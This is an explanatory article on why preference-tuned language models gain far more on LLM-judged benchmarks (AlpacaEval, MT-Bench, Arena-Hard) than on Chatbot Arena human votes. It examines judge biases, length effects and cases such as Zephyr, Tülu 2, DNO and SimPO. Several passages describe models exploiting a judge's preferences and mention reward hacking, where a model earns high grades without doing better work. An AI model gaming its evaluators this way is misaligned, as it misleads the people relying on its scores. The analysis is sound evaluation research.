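# Why preference tuning raises AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores more than Chatbot Arena ratings

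## What do AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure?

AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how well a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from text to produce text, works as a chat assistant. Older tests of language models mostly use questions with known correct answers, such as multiple-choice questions, which a script can score. Much of what people ask of an assistant, such as writing a travel blog post, has no single correct answer, so a judge has to read the responses and decide which is better. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors decide by voting. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use a second language model, called an LLM judge.

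AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are all meant to measure what people prefer. The first two use an LLM judge to grade answers to a fixed set of prompts, and across a wide range of models they produce mostly the same ranking as Chatbot Arena. But preference tuning, which trains a model on judgments of which of two answers is better, often raises a model's scores on these benchmarks a lot and its Chatbot Arena rating much less.

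### Preference tuning in outline

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue a passage but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers usually then do supervised tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. Because the model learns by imitation, someone has to supply every answer.

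For preference tuning, developers produce two answers to a prompt and ask a person, or quite often another language model, only to choose the better one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together make a preference pair.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such pairs in two stages. The developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a number r. They fit it so that the formula

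P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

gives a high probability to the choices in the data. Then the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model holds this process back, and a coefficient β sets how heavy the penalty is. The penalty matters because the reward model only stands in for the people who made the choices.

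Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut that drops the reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes through the algebra. The training problem in the previous paragraph has an exact solution, in which the best model gives answer A the probability

p_best(A) = p_start(A) × e^(r(A)/β) / Z,

where p_start is the probability under the starting model and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(A) = β log(p_best(A)/p_start(A)) + β log Z. Put that into the formula for P(A beats B) and Z cancels, because both answers belong to the same prompt. What remains contains only the model in training and the model it started from. The developers can therefore adjust the model directly, raising the probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones relative to the starting point.

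*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO and reported results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF algorithms, with almost no adjustment of training settings. That made preference tuning much easier for small teams. RLHF uses the preference data to train a reward model, while DPO uses it to train the language model directly (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). People often call both methods "RLHF", but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one of a wider family of preference methods.

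### AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval began as a development tool for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. It has 805 prompts, each a single request with no follow-up. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) says that AlpacaEval's makers chose the prompts to represent what users typed into Alpaca's public demo.

The tested model writes one answer to each prompt. A fixed baseline model has already answered the same prompts. The LLM judge then compares the two answers, presented in random order, and outputs a preference. The win rate is the average preference for the tested model over all 805 prompts, expressed as a percentage. A baseline compared with itself scores 50% by construction, and if model X has a win rate of 30% against model Y, then Y has a win rate of 70% against X.

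The benchmark has two versions, and the difference matters when comparing papers. According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation, version 1 uses OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge, which picks a winner. Version 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo for both roles, so the judge compares every answer with one from the same model family. It also replaces the pick with a probability taken from the judge's output, so a narrow preference might count as 0.6 of a win instead of a whole one.

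The stronger baseline in version 2 lowered all the win rates. Alpaca's 7-billion-parameter model fell from 26.5% in version 1 to 2.6% in version 2, and GPT-4 fell from 95.3% to 23.6%. A win rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the baseline. Version 2 now also reports a length-controlled win rate by default, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

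### MT-Bench and Arena-Hard

MT-Bench comes from LMSYS, the group of university researchers that also started Chatbot Arena. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) reports that, after running the site for two months, the researchers sorted users' prompts into eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, and two kinds of knowledge question. They then wrote ten questions for each category.

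Each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench has two turns. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades the answer to each turn from 1 to 10, and the MT-Bench score is the mean of the 160 grades. It grades one model's answers at a time, without comparing them to a baseline. Its instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider.

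The scale has a fixed top grade, which leaves little room for strong models. GPT-4 already scored 8.99 in June 2023. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found that MT-Bench could tell apart 22.6% of the possible pairs among 20 leading models with 95% confidence.

Li and colleagues' own benchmark, Arena-Hard, reached 87.4%, largely because its questions were harder. They started with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena, removed duplicates, non-English text and longer conversations, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for problem-solving. They dropped any prompt with fewer than six of the seven and any topic with an average below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics, for a total of 500.

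This first version uses GPT-4-0314, an early release of GPT-4, as the baseline and usually GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, according to the *Arena-Hard-Auto* dataset page. The judge writes its own solution before comparing the two answers on a five-point scale. It judges each prompt twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, so a model's score is based on 1,000 verdicts, and big losses lower it more than narrow ones.

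Version 2 has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). The hard prompts include 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the baseline. The official setup now uses Google's Gemini 2.5 as the judge and applies style control, a statistical adjustment for differences in length and formatting. GPT-4.1 is the alternative judge.

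Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran the GPT-4.1 judge three times on the same answers, with nothing changed. The overall score moved by about one point, but on average 21.2% of the prompts had a different outcome from one run to the next, mostly prompts where the two answers were close. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. A judged benchmark's average is therefore fairly stable, even though its individual verdicts are much less so. Even one point can matter on a crowded leaderboard, since the three runs would have placed the tested model 11th, 7th and 11th among 28.

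### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, opened in spring 2023. A visitor types any prompt, and two models chosen by the site answer it side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

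Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, with 77% of conversations in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a later total of over 3 million votes. The prompts cover many topics. Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topic clusters, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts. The voters are probably less varied, since Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models. The votes are about helpfulness and only slightly about safety.

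A win rate against one baseline won't do here, because the site has dozens of models and most pairs meet rarely. The site computes a rating for each model instead. At its launch it borrowed the Elo system from chess, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains. If one model's rating is d points above another's, the probability that it wins a contest between them is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In the December 2023 update to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 Turbo had 1217 points and Tulu-2-DPO-70B, an open model tuned with DPO, had 1105. With that 112-point lead, voters should prefer GPT-4 Turbo in about 66 of 100 contests, since 1/(1 + 10^(−112/400)) ≈ 0.66. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points about 51.4%.

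Rearranging the formula as d = 400 × log10(P/(1 − P)) converts a win rate into a rating difference, so AlpacaEval results can be compared with Arena ratings. Suppose tuning raises a model's AlpacaEval win rate from 20% to 30% against the same baseline. If Arena voters had the same preferences as the AlpacaEval judge and asked similar questions, the tuned model should be rated about 94 points above its predecessor. A much smaller rise on Chatbot Arena would mean that the voters have different preferences from the judge or ask different kinds of questions.

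In the same December update, LMSYS switched Chatbot Arena's ratings from Elo to the Bradley–Terry model. Elo adjusts ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because their skill changes, but most of the models on the site stay fixed. Bradley–Terry fits all the votes at once, ignores their order, and counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. RLHF uses the same formula, apart from the choice of units, to train a reward model, which rates individual answers rather than whole models.

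### Why researchers came to trust LLM judges

The case for using GPT-4 in place of human judges rests largely on *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MT-Bench and tested GPT-4 as a judge. Six models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions. They ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had been trained only to predict text. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them, and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also compared answers from these models, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. If its two verdicts conflicted, the researchers counted a tie.

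"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" defines agreement between GPT-4 and people as the chance that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a random question, and agreement among people as the chance that two different people do. On the first turn of MT-Bench, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%. In a sample of 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time without ties and 64% with them.

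These high agreement rates helped make LLM judges respectable, but they somewhat overstate the judge's reliability. The 85% figure covers 859 of 1,343 comparisons, and the excluded third includes the cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Many of the remaining comparisons were easy, because almost anyone can tell GPT-4's answer from LLaMA-13B's. For pairs of models close in quality, agreement dropped to about 70%, against 50% for guessing. This lower figure is the relevant one for most papers on preference tuning, which typically compare similar models, such as a model before and after tuning or two versions of one training method.

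The comparison with people also has a problem, which Zheng and colleagues point out. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters. So a judge that always sided with the majority would beat the human figure even if its judgments were no better than people's. The highest agreement a judge could reach is the rate at which individual people agree with the majority. That rate was 90%, and GPT-4 was five points below it.

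The AlpacaEval team ran a separate check in which crowd workers gave four judgments on each of about 650 prompts. The GPT-4 judge matched the majority 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single worker. Again, the judge did at least as well as one person, but it still disagreed with the majority about 31% of the time.

Votes on Chatbot Arena are also an imperfect standard. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students, who could use a search engine to check facts, to rejudge contests from the site. The site's voters agreed with these experts 72% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Most of the gap between these rates came from voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. In contests between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 81% of cases, while the two experts preferred it in 89% and 87%.

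Zheng and colleagues also named the biases that later work kept returning to.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of the order in which the answers are shown. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showing each pair to the judge models in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and favored whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent in only 24%. The bias almost vanished when one answer was clearly better, and judging in both orders removes much of what remains.

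Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for it using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the rephrased copy was placed before the original, so an answer with five points now had ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4. The padding was crude, however, and a judge that notices repetition may still reward an answer that is long without repeating itself.

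The evidence on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, was weaker. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues drew no firm conclusion. They could not separate a model's style from the quality of its answers well enough to run a controlled test.

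The agreement study tested models as they were in 2023. High agreement on those models, even in a larger sample, cannot show that the judge and people will still agree once developers start working to raise the judge's score. AlpacaEval soon ran into this problem. Its makers had not corrected for length and style because the human judgments in their data showed preferences similar to the judge's. Dubois and colleagues later reported that, once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could exploit those preferences in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

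### Cost, speed and what "harder to game" means

Researchers use judged benchmarks anyway, mainly because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, 1,000 judgments cost $300 and take about ten hours with crowd workers, compared with $13.60 and 24 minutes with version 1's GPT-4 judge. A full run of version 2 costs under $10 and takes less than three minutes. The costs per model in the table come from Li and colleagues.

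| Measure | Prompts | Who decides | Score | Cost per tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805, one turn each | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | $10 |
| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | GPT-4 | Mean grade from 1 to 10 | $10 |
| Arena-Hard, first version | 500, one turn each | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate against GPT-4-0314 | $20 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' own, 10,000 or more | Visitors | Rating from votes | Very high |

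A team can use AlpacaEval to compare ten values of β in DPO for less than $100 and in an afternoon at most. Chatbot Arena was collecting 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day in early 2024, and the average model had about 8,000. Even if every visitor had voted only on the team's models, collecting that many votes would have taken four to eight days for each of the ten. Dubois and colleagues say that developers cannot use the site for day-to-day model development.

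The features that make Chatbot Arena impractical also make it harder for a developer to raise a model's score without giving people better answers. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and MT-Bench's 80 are public and fixed, so a developer can prepare for them, or they can end up in the training data by accident. Visitors to Chatbot Arena bring new prompts every day. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench also use a known model as the judge, with published instructions, so anyone can run the judge thousands of times, keep the version of their own model that scores highest, and repeat the process. On Chatbot Arena, a developer has to guess what voters prefer, and each vote takes a person's time.

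Arena-Hard falls between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. Its prompts come from Chatbot Arena users, and Li and colleagues estimate that filtering another 200,000 to build a new set would cost about $500. But developers can prepare for a published set as easily as for AlpacaEval's, and they can query its judge as many times as they are willing to pay for.

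## How far have automatic scores run ahead of human votes?

Nathan Lambert, who worked on preference tuning at the Allen Institute for AI, called this gap the "chattiness paradox" in *How RLHF works, part 2*, a spring 2024 essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. Developers were using preference tuning mostly to raise their scores on AlpacaEval and similar benchmarks, and their Arena ratings were not rising in proportion. Lambert wrote that DPO and related methods, used with restraint, make a model more enjoyable and easier to work with, and often add a few points on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval. But he complained that many teams took these methods much too far and published "obviously meaningless" scores. He named two papers, on Direct Nash Optimization and on Self-Rewarding Language Models, and two company models, from Snorkel AI and Contextual AI.

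Lambert has since revised the passage and retitled it "The Chattiness Balance" in *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to his textbook on RLHF. He still holds that the large gains on judged benchmarks come without proportional gains on Chatbot Arena, and that the published scores ranged from misleading to meaningless. In 2024 he wrote that no tuning could make a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model actually beat GPT-4, but the book limits this claim to models from autumn 2023 or soon after, and to comprehensive benchmarks. As an example of restraint, the book adds that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, chose a final version with better scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning over versions that did better with LLM judges.

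The claim that Arena ratings don't rise in proportion to benchmark scores is much weaker than the claim that they don't rise at all. If automatically judged benchmarks overstate a real gain, a tuned model's Arena rating should rise, but by less than its benchmark scores suggest. If there is no gain, the rating should stay the same. Telling these cases apart requires a model with both kinds of score, and ideally Arena votes on the same model before tuning, but few models have all of these.

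### Zephyr and Tülu 2

Zephyr-7B, from the AI company Hugging Face, brought DPO wide attention in October 2023. To build it, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to imitate about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models and GPT-4's ratings of them. For each prompt, they used the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one. The method needed no human judgments, and a training run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

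The main result reported for Zephyr 7B was an MT-Bench score of 7.34, against 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times the size that Meta had tuned on a large amount of human feedback. Chatbot Arena voters preferred the Llama model, and in December 2023 Chiang and colleagues reported ratings of 1069 for it and 1045 for Zephyr. Each model had more than 8,000 votes, so chance probably doesn't explain the 24-point gap. But the gap is small, and Llama 2 Chat 70B should win only about 53 of 100 contests. Zephyr therefore did come close to the much larger model, although MT-Bench was wrong to place it ahead.

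AlpacaEval 1 ranked the two models in the right order, with Zephyr at 90.6% and Llama 2 Chat 70B at 92.7%, but the gap between them depended on the judge. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a single release of GPT-4 as the judge and reported 86.3% for Zephyr and 94.5% for Llama 2 Chat 70B. Tunstall and colleagues had themselves warned that AlpacaEval's prompts might not represent real use, and that Zephyr was much weaker than commercial models at mathematics and coding.

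Ivison and colleagues tested whether Zephyr's recipe would work on larger models. They trained three sizes of Llama 2 to imitate about 326,000 example answers, which produced the Tülu 2 models, and then trained these with DPO on UltraFeedback. For the 70B model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 1 win rate from 86.6% to 95.1% and the MT-Bench score from 7.49 to 7.89. That put the open model ahead of GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 release of GPT-4, which had an AlpacaEval win rate of 91.2%.

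Lambert, a co-author of both papers, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* that Tülu's win rate rose by five points in the first pass through the preference data, by four in the second and only marginally in the third. At the time, he was not sure that small gains with a biased GPT-4 judge meant the model was changing in the way the team wanted. He also suspected contamination that would be hard to measure, because GPT-4 had both rated the training data and judged the benchmarks. LMSYS was about to put the model on Chatbot Arena for a week or two, which would give a better idea of how it compared with other models.

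Human votes gave Tülu 2 DPO 70B a rating of 1105 and GPT-4-0613 a rating of 1153, so people should prefer GPT-4-0613 in about 57 of 100 contests. Converted into rating points, the two models' AlpacaEval win rates would have put Tülu 109 points ahead instead of 48 behind. Some of this error comes from AlpacaEval 1's weak baseline, which strong models beat about nine times in ten, leaving little room to separate them. GPT-3.5 Turbo also finished slightly above GPT-4-0613, with 91.8%. MT-Bench ranked the three models in the same order as the votes, with scores of 9.18 for GPT-4-0613, 8.39 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7.89 for Tülu. Ivison and colleagues called the conflict curious.

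The December ratings include Tülu only with DPO, so they do not show directly how much DPO added. But they make the AlpacaEval gain hard to believe. Tülu's score rose from 86.6% to 95.1% with DPO, which is equivalent to 191 rating points. If voters had seen an improvement that large, Tülu without DPO would have been rated about 914, roughly 100 points below the lowest of the 16 models in the December table. WizardLM-70B, which Tunstall and colleagues list as trained by imitation alone, was rated 1096, nine points below Tülu. The two models had different training data, so this gap does not measure the effect of DPO, but it suggests that the effect on voters was far smaller than 191 points.

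Still, no other openly released model in the table had a higher rating than Tülu, which was about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 1112. Its rating is based on 2,922 votes and has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models and Direct Nash Optimization

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let a model produce its own preference data. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a preference pair for DPO. The researchers ran this loop twice, using the improved model to write and grade the answers the second time.

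The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 9.9% after supervised tuning to 15.4% after the first loop and 20.4% after the second, which put the final model above GPT-4-0613 (15.8%), Claude 2 and Gemini Pro. But its MT-Bench score, which rose from 6.78 to 7.25, was still almost two points below the 9.18 that Ivison and colleagues list for GPT-4-0613.

Yuan and colleagues also ran a small human test on 50 prompts, comparing each version's answers with those of a model that had only had supervised tuning. Three of the researchers judged every pair without being told which model had written which answer, and the majority decided. Later versions won by larger margins, in agreement with GPT-4's verdicts. This is some evidence of a real gain over the starting point, but not of how the models compare with GPT-4. The judges had also built the models, and they could often have guessed which answer came from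 the later version because average answer length had grown from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary and say they don't yet fully understand the effects of length or reward hacking, in which a model earns high grades without doing better work.

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) based DNO, the method in *Direct Nash Optimization*, on a game in which two models compete for a judge's preference. A model is at the game's equilibrium if no rival can beat it more than half the time. The version they ran is close to repeated DPO. In each round, the model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo rates them alongside an answer of its own. Pairs with a large enough difference in rating go into a DPO-style update, and the next round starts from the updated model.

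Six rounds of preference tuning on about 600,000 prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Orca-2.5, a 7B model, from 7.0% to 34.4%, or from 10.8% to 33.1% with length control. Rosset and colleagues reported that the tuned model outperformed GPT-4-0613, Mistral Large and the 70B self-rewarding model. In their MT-Bench results, however, its score rose only from 6.88 to 6.97. It had peaked at 7.42 after the second round, then fell while the AlpacaEval score kept rising. Two more passes of supervised training, with no preference tuning, raised the same starting model's MT-Bench score to 7.13. Rosset and colleagues trusted AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many prompts and its scores correlate strongly with Arena ratings across many models.

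Scoring above GPT-4-0613 on AlpacaEval 2 also means less than it seems to. The table below converts win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, as listed by Yuan and colleagues and by Rosset and colleagues, into rating points. The last column gives the actual difference in Arena ratings in December 2023.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Points behind GPT-4 Turbo, implied by win rate | Points behind GPT-4 Turbo, by votes |
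|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 15.8% | 291 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 14.1% | 313 | 105 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 13.9% | 317 | 148 |
| Vicuna-33B | 12.7% | 335 | 124 |
| Self-Rewarding 70B | 20.4% | 236 | No votes found |
| DNO 7B | 34.4% | 112 | No votes found |

The judge rated the first four models far below GPT-4 Turbo and within 44 points of one another. Voters rated all four much closer to GPT-4 Turbo but spread them over 84 points, with GPT-4-0613 well ahead of the other three. A small increase in the judge's rating was therefore enough for a tuned model to pass all four, including GPT-4-0613.

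The claim that the DNO model beats GPT-4-0613 fails even if voters agreed with the judge and preferred the DNO model to GPT-4 Turbo in 34.4% of contests. GPT-4 Turbo had a rating of 1217, so that win rate would put the DNO model at about 1105. That would be an excellent result for a 7B model, but it is 48 points below GPT-4-0613. The DNO model comes out ahead only if one also accepts the judge's low score for GPT-4-0613, which voters rated more highly than the judge did.

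The high AlpacaEval scores are reproducible. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, found no public code for the practical version of DNO and no earlier independent re-implementation, so they built their own. Three rounds of training raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. This again put a small tuned model ahead of a much larger one, as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, nearly nine times its size, scored 41.4%.

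Tsai and colleagues are cautious about this result. GPT-4o wrote the model answers, rated the training data, served as the opponent and judged the result. They trained each configuration only once and never compared the 8B and 70B models head to head. They also point out that other researchers had already used a different method to make a small Llama 3 model outscore the 70B version on AlpacaEval 2, so such a result doesn't by itself show that an algorithm is better. When they replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B as the rater of the training answers, 62% of the gain remained, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on using the same model as rater and judge. But all of this evidence comes from AlpacaEval, and it is still unknown whether people would prefer the tuned model.

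### Starling and SimPO

Lambert's example of preference tuning done well is Starling-LM-7B-beta, released in March 2024. Its developers started with OpenChat, another group's chat model. They trained a reward model on rankings of several answers at a time, then tuned OpenChat against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Starling moved up ten places on Chatbot Arena. Its answers also became longer, but Lambert thinks the extra length was good enough to help voters.

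Ten places is a clear rise in rank but may not be a large rise in rating, because models in the middle of the leaderboard have similar ratings. In the December 2023 table, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat 70B were ten places but only 43 points apart, which implies a 56% win rate for the higher-rated model. The full leaderboard had more than twice as many models, so the rating gap across ten places could be smaller there.

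The first Starling model, which also started from OpenChat, scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, against 7.81 for OpenChat-3.5. Its December Arena rating was 1083, against 1077, a difference well within the margin of error given the number of votes each model had. Starling also scored higher on MT-Bench than Tülu 2 DPO 70B and Claude Instant, but its Arena rating was 22 points below Tülu's and 25 below Claude Instant's.

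The best counterexample to a sweeping version of Lambert's claim comes from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*. SimPO is a variant of DPO that leaves out the comparison with the starting model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one):

r(A) = (β / |A|) × log p(A),

where |A| is the number of tokens in answer A. Training also requires the chosen answer to lead by a margin γ, so that

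P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B) − γ))).

Averaging matters because a long answer nearly always has a lower total probability than a short one. If the score used the total, training would have to inflate the probability of long chosen answers to score them above shorter rejected ones. Meng and colleagues found that removing the division by length led to longer and worse text.

"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" built its strongest model from Gemma-2-9B-it, a small chat model from Google, using a separate reward model to pick out Gemma's best and worst answers for training. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, and the raw win rate from 38.1% to 65.9%. The average answer grew modestly, from 1,571 to 1,833 characters. On Chatbot Arena the model went from 36th place to 25th, and on 16 September 2024 it ranked first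 among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

So a very high AlpacaEval score can accompany a real improvement that voters notice, but the score was still exaggerated. With length control, the tuned Gemma scored more than 17 points above the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which had 55.0%. If that lead were accurate, a 9B model would have been among the strongest assistants available, but voters ranked it 25th. The length-controlled gain is also equivalent to about 160 rating points, which would have been most of the gap between Zephyr and GPT-4 Turbo on the December 2023 leaderboard.

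### What the votes can and cannot settle

Preference tuning raises AlpacaEval scores much more than MT-Bench scores. DPO took the 7B version of Tülu 2 from 73.9% to 85.1% on AlpacaEval 1, while its MT-Bench score slipped from 6.30 to 6.27. When Meng and colleagues used SimPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.1% to 32.1%, but its MT-Bench grade from GPT-4 rose only from 7.5 to 7.6. MT-Bench scores can also be misleading, as the Zephyr and first Starling results show, but the claims about beating GPT-4 all came from AlpacaEval.

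The next table sets the judged scores beside the votes. An arrow joins the scores before and after preference tuning.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% after tuning (version 1) | 7.34 after tuning | 1045; Llama 2 Chat 70B had 1069 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | 86.6% → 95.1% (version 1) | 7.49 → 7.89 | 1105; GPT-4-0613 had 1153 |
| Self-Rewarding 70B | 9.9% → 20.4% (version 2) | 6.78 → 7.25 | No entry found |
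| DNO 7B | 7.0% → 34.4% (version 2) | 6.88 → 6.97 | No entry found |
| Starling-LM-7B-alpha | – | 7.81 → 8.09 | 1077 → 1083 |
| Starling-LM-7B-beta | – | – | Up ten places |
| Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO | 38.1% → 65.9% (version 2) | – | 36th → 25th |

Five of these seven models have Arena votes, and the other two are the ones whose papers Lambert criticised by name. Chatbot Arena's table of models for 15 February 2024, in a version edited by gblazex in *Update leaderboard_table_20240215.csv*, has 78 entries. They include Tülu 2 DPO, Zephyr and the first Starling, but not the self-rewarding model, which was then about a month old. The DNO paper came out later, in April 2024, and uses AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena ratings as its evidence of human preference. Lambert argues against both papers that models of that size could not match GPT-4 at the time. That is a good argument about how the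 models rank against GPT-4, but it doesn't settle whether tuning improved them.

The claim that preference tuning changes votes little therefore rests on a handful of models, and only three of them can be compared with their own starting points. The first Starling gained six points, which could easily be chance. The true change could be anything from a small loss to a gain of about 20 points, so this result doesn't show that tuning had no effect. The second Starling and the SimPO model both climbed the leaderboard, which shows that tuning had some effect on voters. The votes on Tülu and the SimPO model support the weaker claim that AlpacaEval greatly exaggerates how good a tuned model is compared with the strongest commercial ones.

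These few models are probably not typical. A model can collect votes only if its developers make it available, and Lambert says that many papers with striking scores released no weights, or released weights that few people used. Developers also have more reason to enter a model they expect the public to like. The models with the least believable scores are therefore the least likely to be tested by human voters, and the average gap across all published models could be wider than the one in the table.

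## Why does preference tuning please an LLM judge more than it pleases people?

Preference tuning makes a model produce more of whatever its training labels reward. In much of the published work, a model of GPT-4's class supplies those labels and a model of the same class later judges the benchmark, so tuning moves the model toward the judge's preferences. People share some of these preferences, but to a different degree. A change in how answers look can therefore raise the judge's scores a lot while having little effect on how people vote.

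An invented example shows how large a gap this can open. Suppose quality and style each add to the log-odds of winning, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of a win. One unit of log-odds equals about 174 points of Arena rating. The judge and the voters agree about quality but weigh style differently:

judge's log-odds = quality + 0.8 × style

voters' log-odds = quality + 0.1 × style

When two answers are equally good, this judge picks the one with an extra unit of style 69% of the time, and voters pick it 52.5% of the time. If tuning adds 0.1 to a model's quality and 1.0 to its style, its log-odds of winning with the judge rise by 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, which takes a win rate of 20% to about 38%. With voters, the log-odds rise by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which adds about 35 points to the Arena rating. Voters would prefer the tuned model to its predecessor in about 55 of 100 contests. On the Arena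 scale, the gain with the judge would be 156 points.

Suppose a second team starts from the same model, adds 0.5 to quality and leaves style alone. The model's judged win rate rises only from 20% to 29%, but its Arena rating rises by 87 points. The benchmark ranks the first team's model higher, even though voters would rate the second team's 52 points higher.

The first team's tuning added ten times as much style as quality, a ratio that is also invented. But there are reasons in the data and the training formula to expect ordinary preference tuning to add more style than quality.

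### Preference labels from GPT-4

Teams use AI labels mainly because human labels are expensive. Lambert puts a fairly small contract for human preference data at about $500,000 and says many newcomers use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, while a pair written by one open model and labelled by another costs about one cent. A few hundred dollars' worth of the synthetic pairs produced most of the available gain in helpfulness, and human data became competitive only at $13,000. But an LLM judge measured that gain, so part of the advantage could come from preferences that the labelling model and the judge share.

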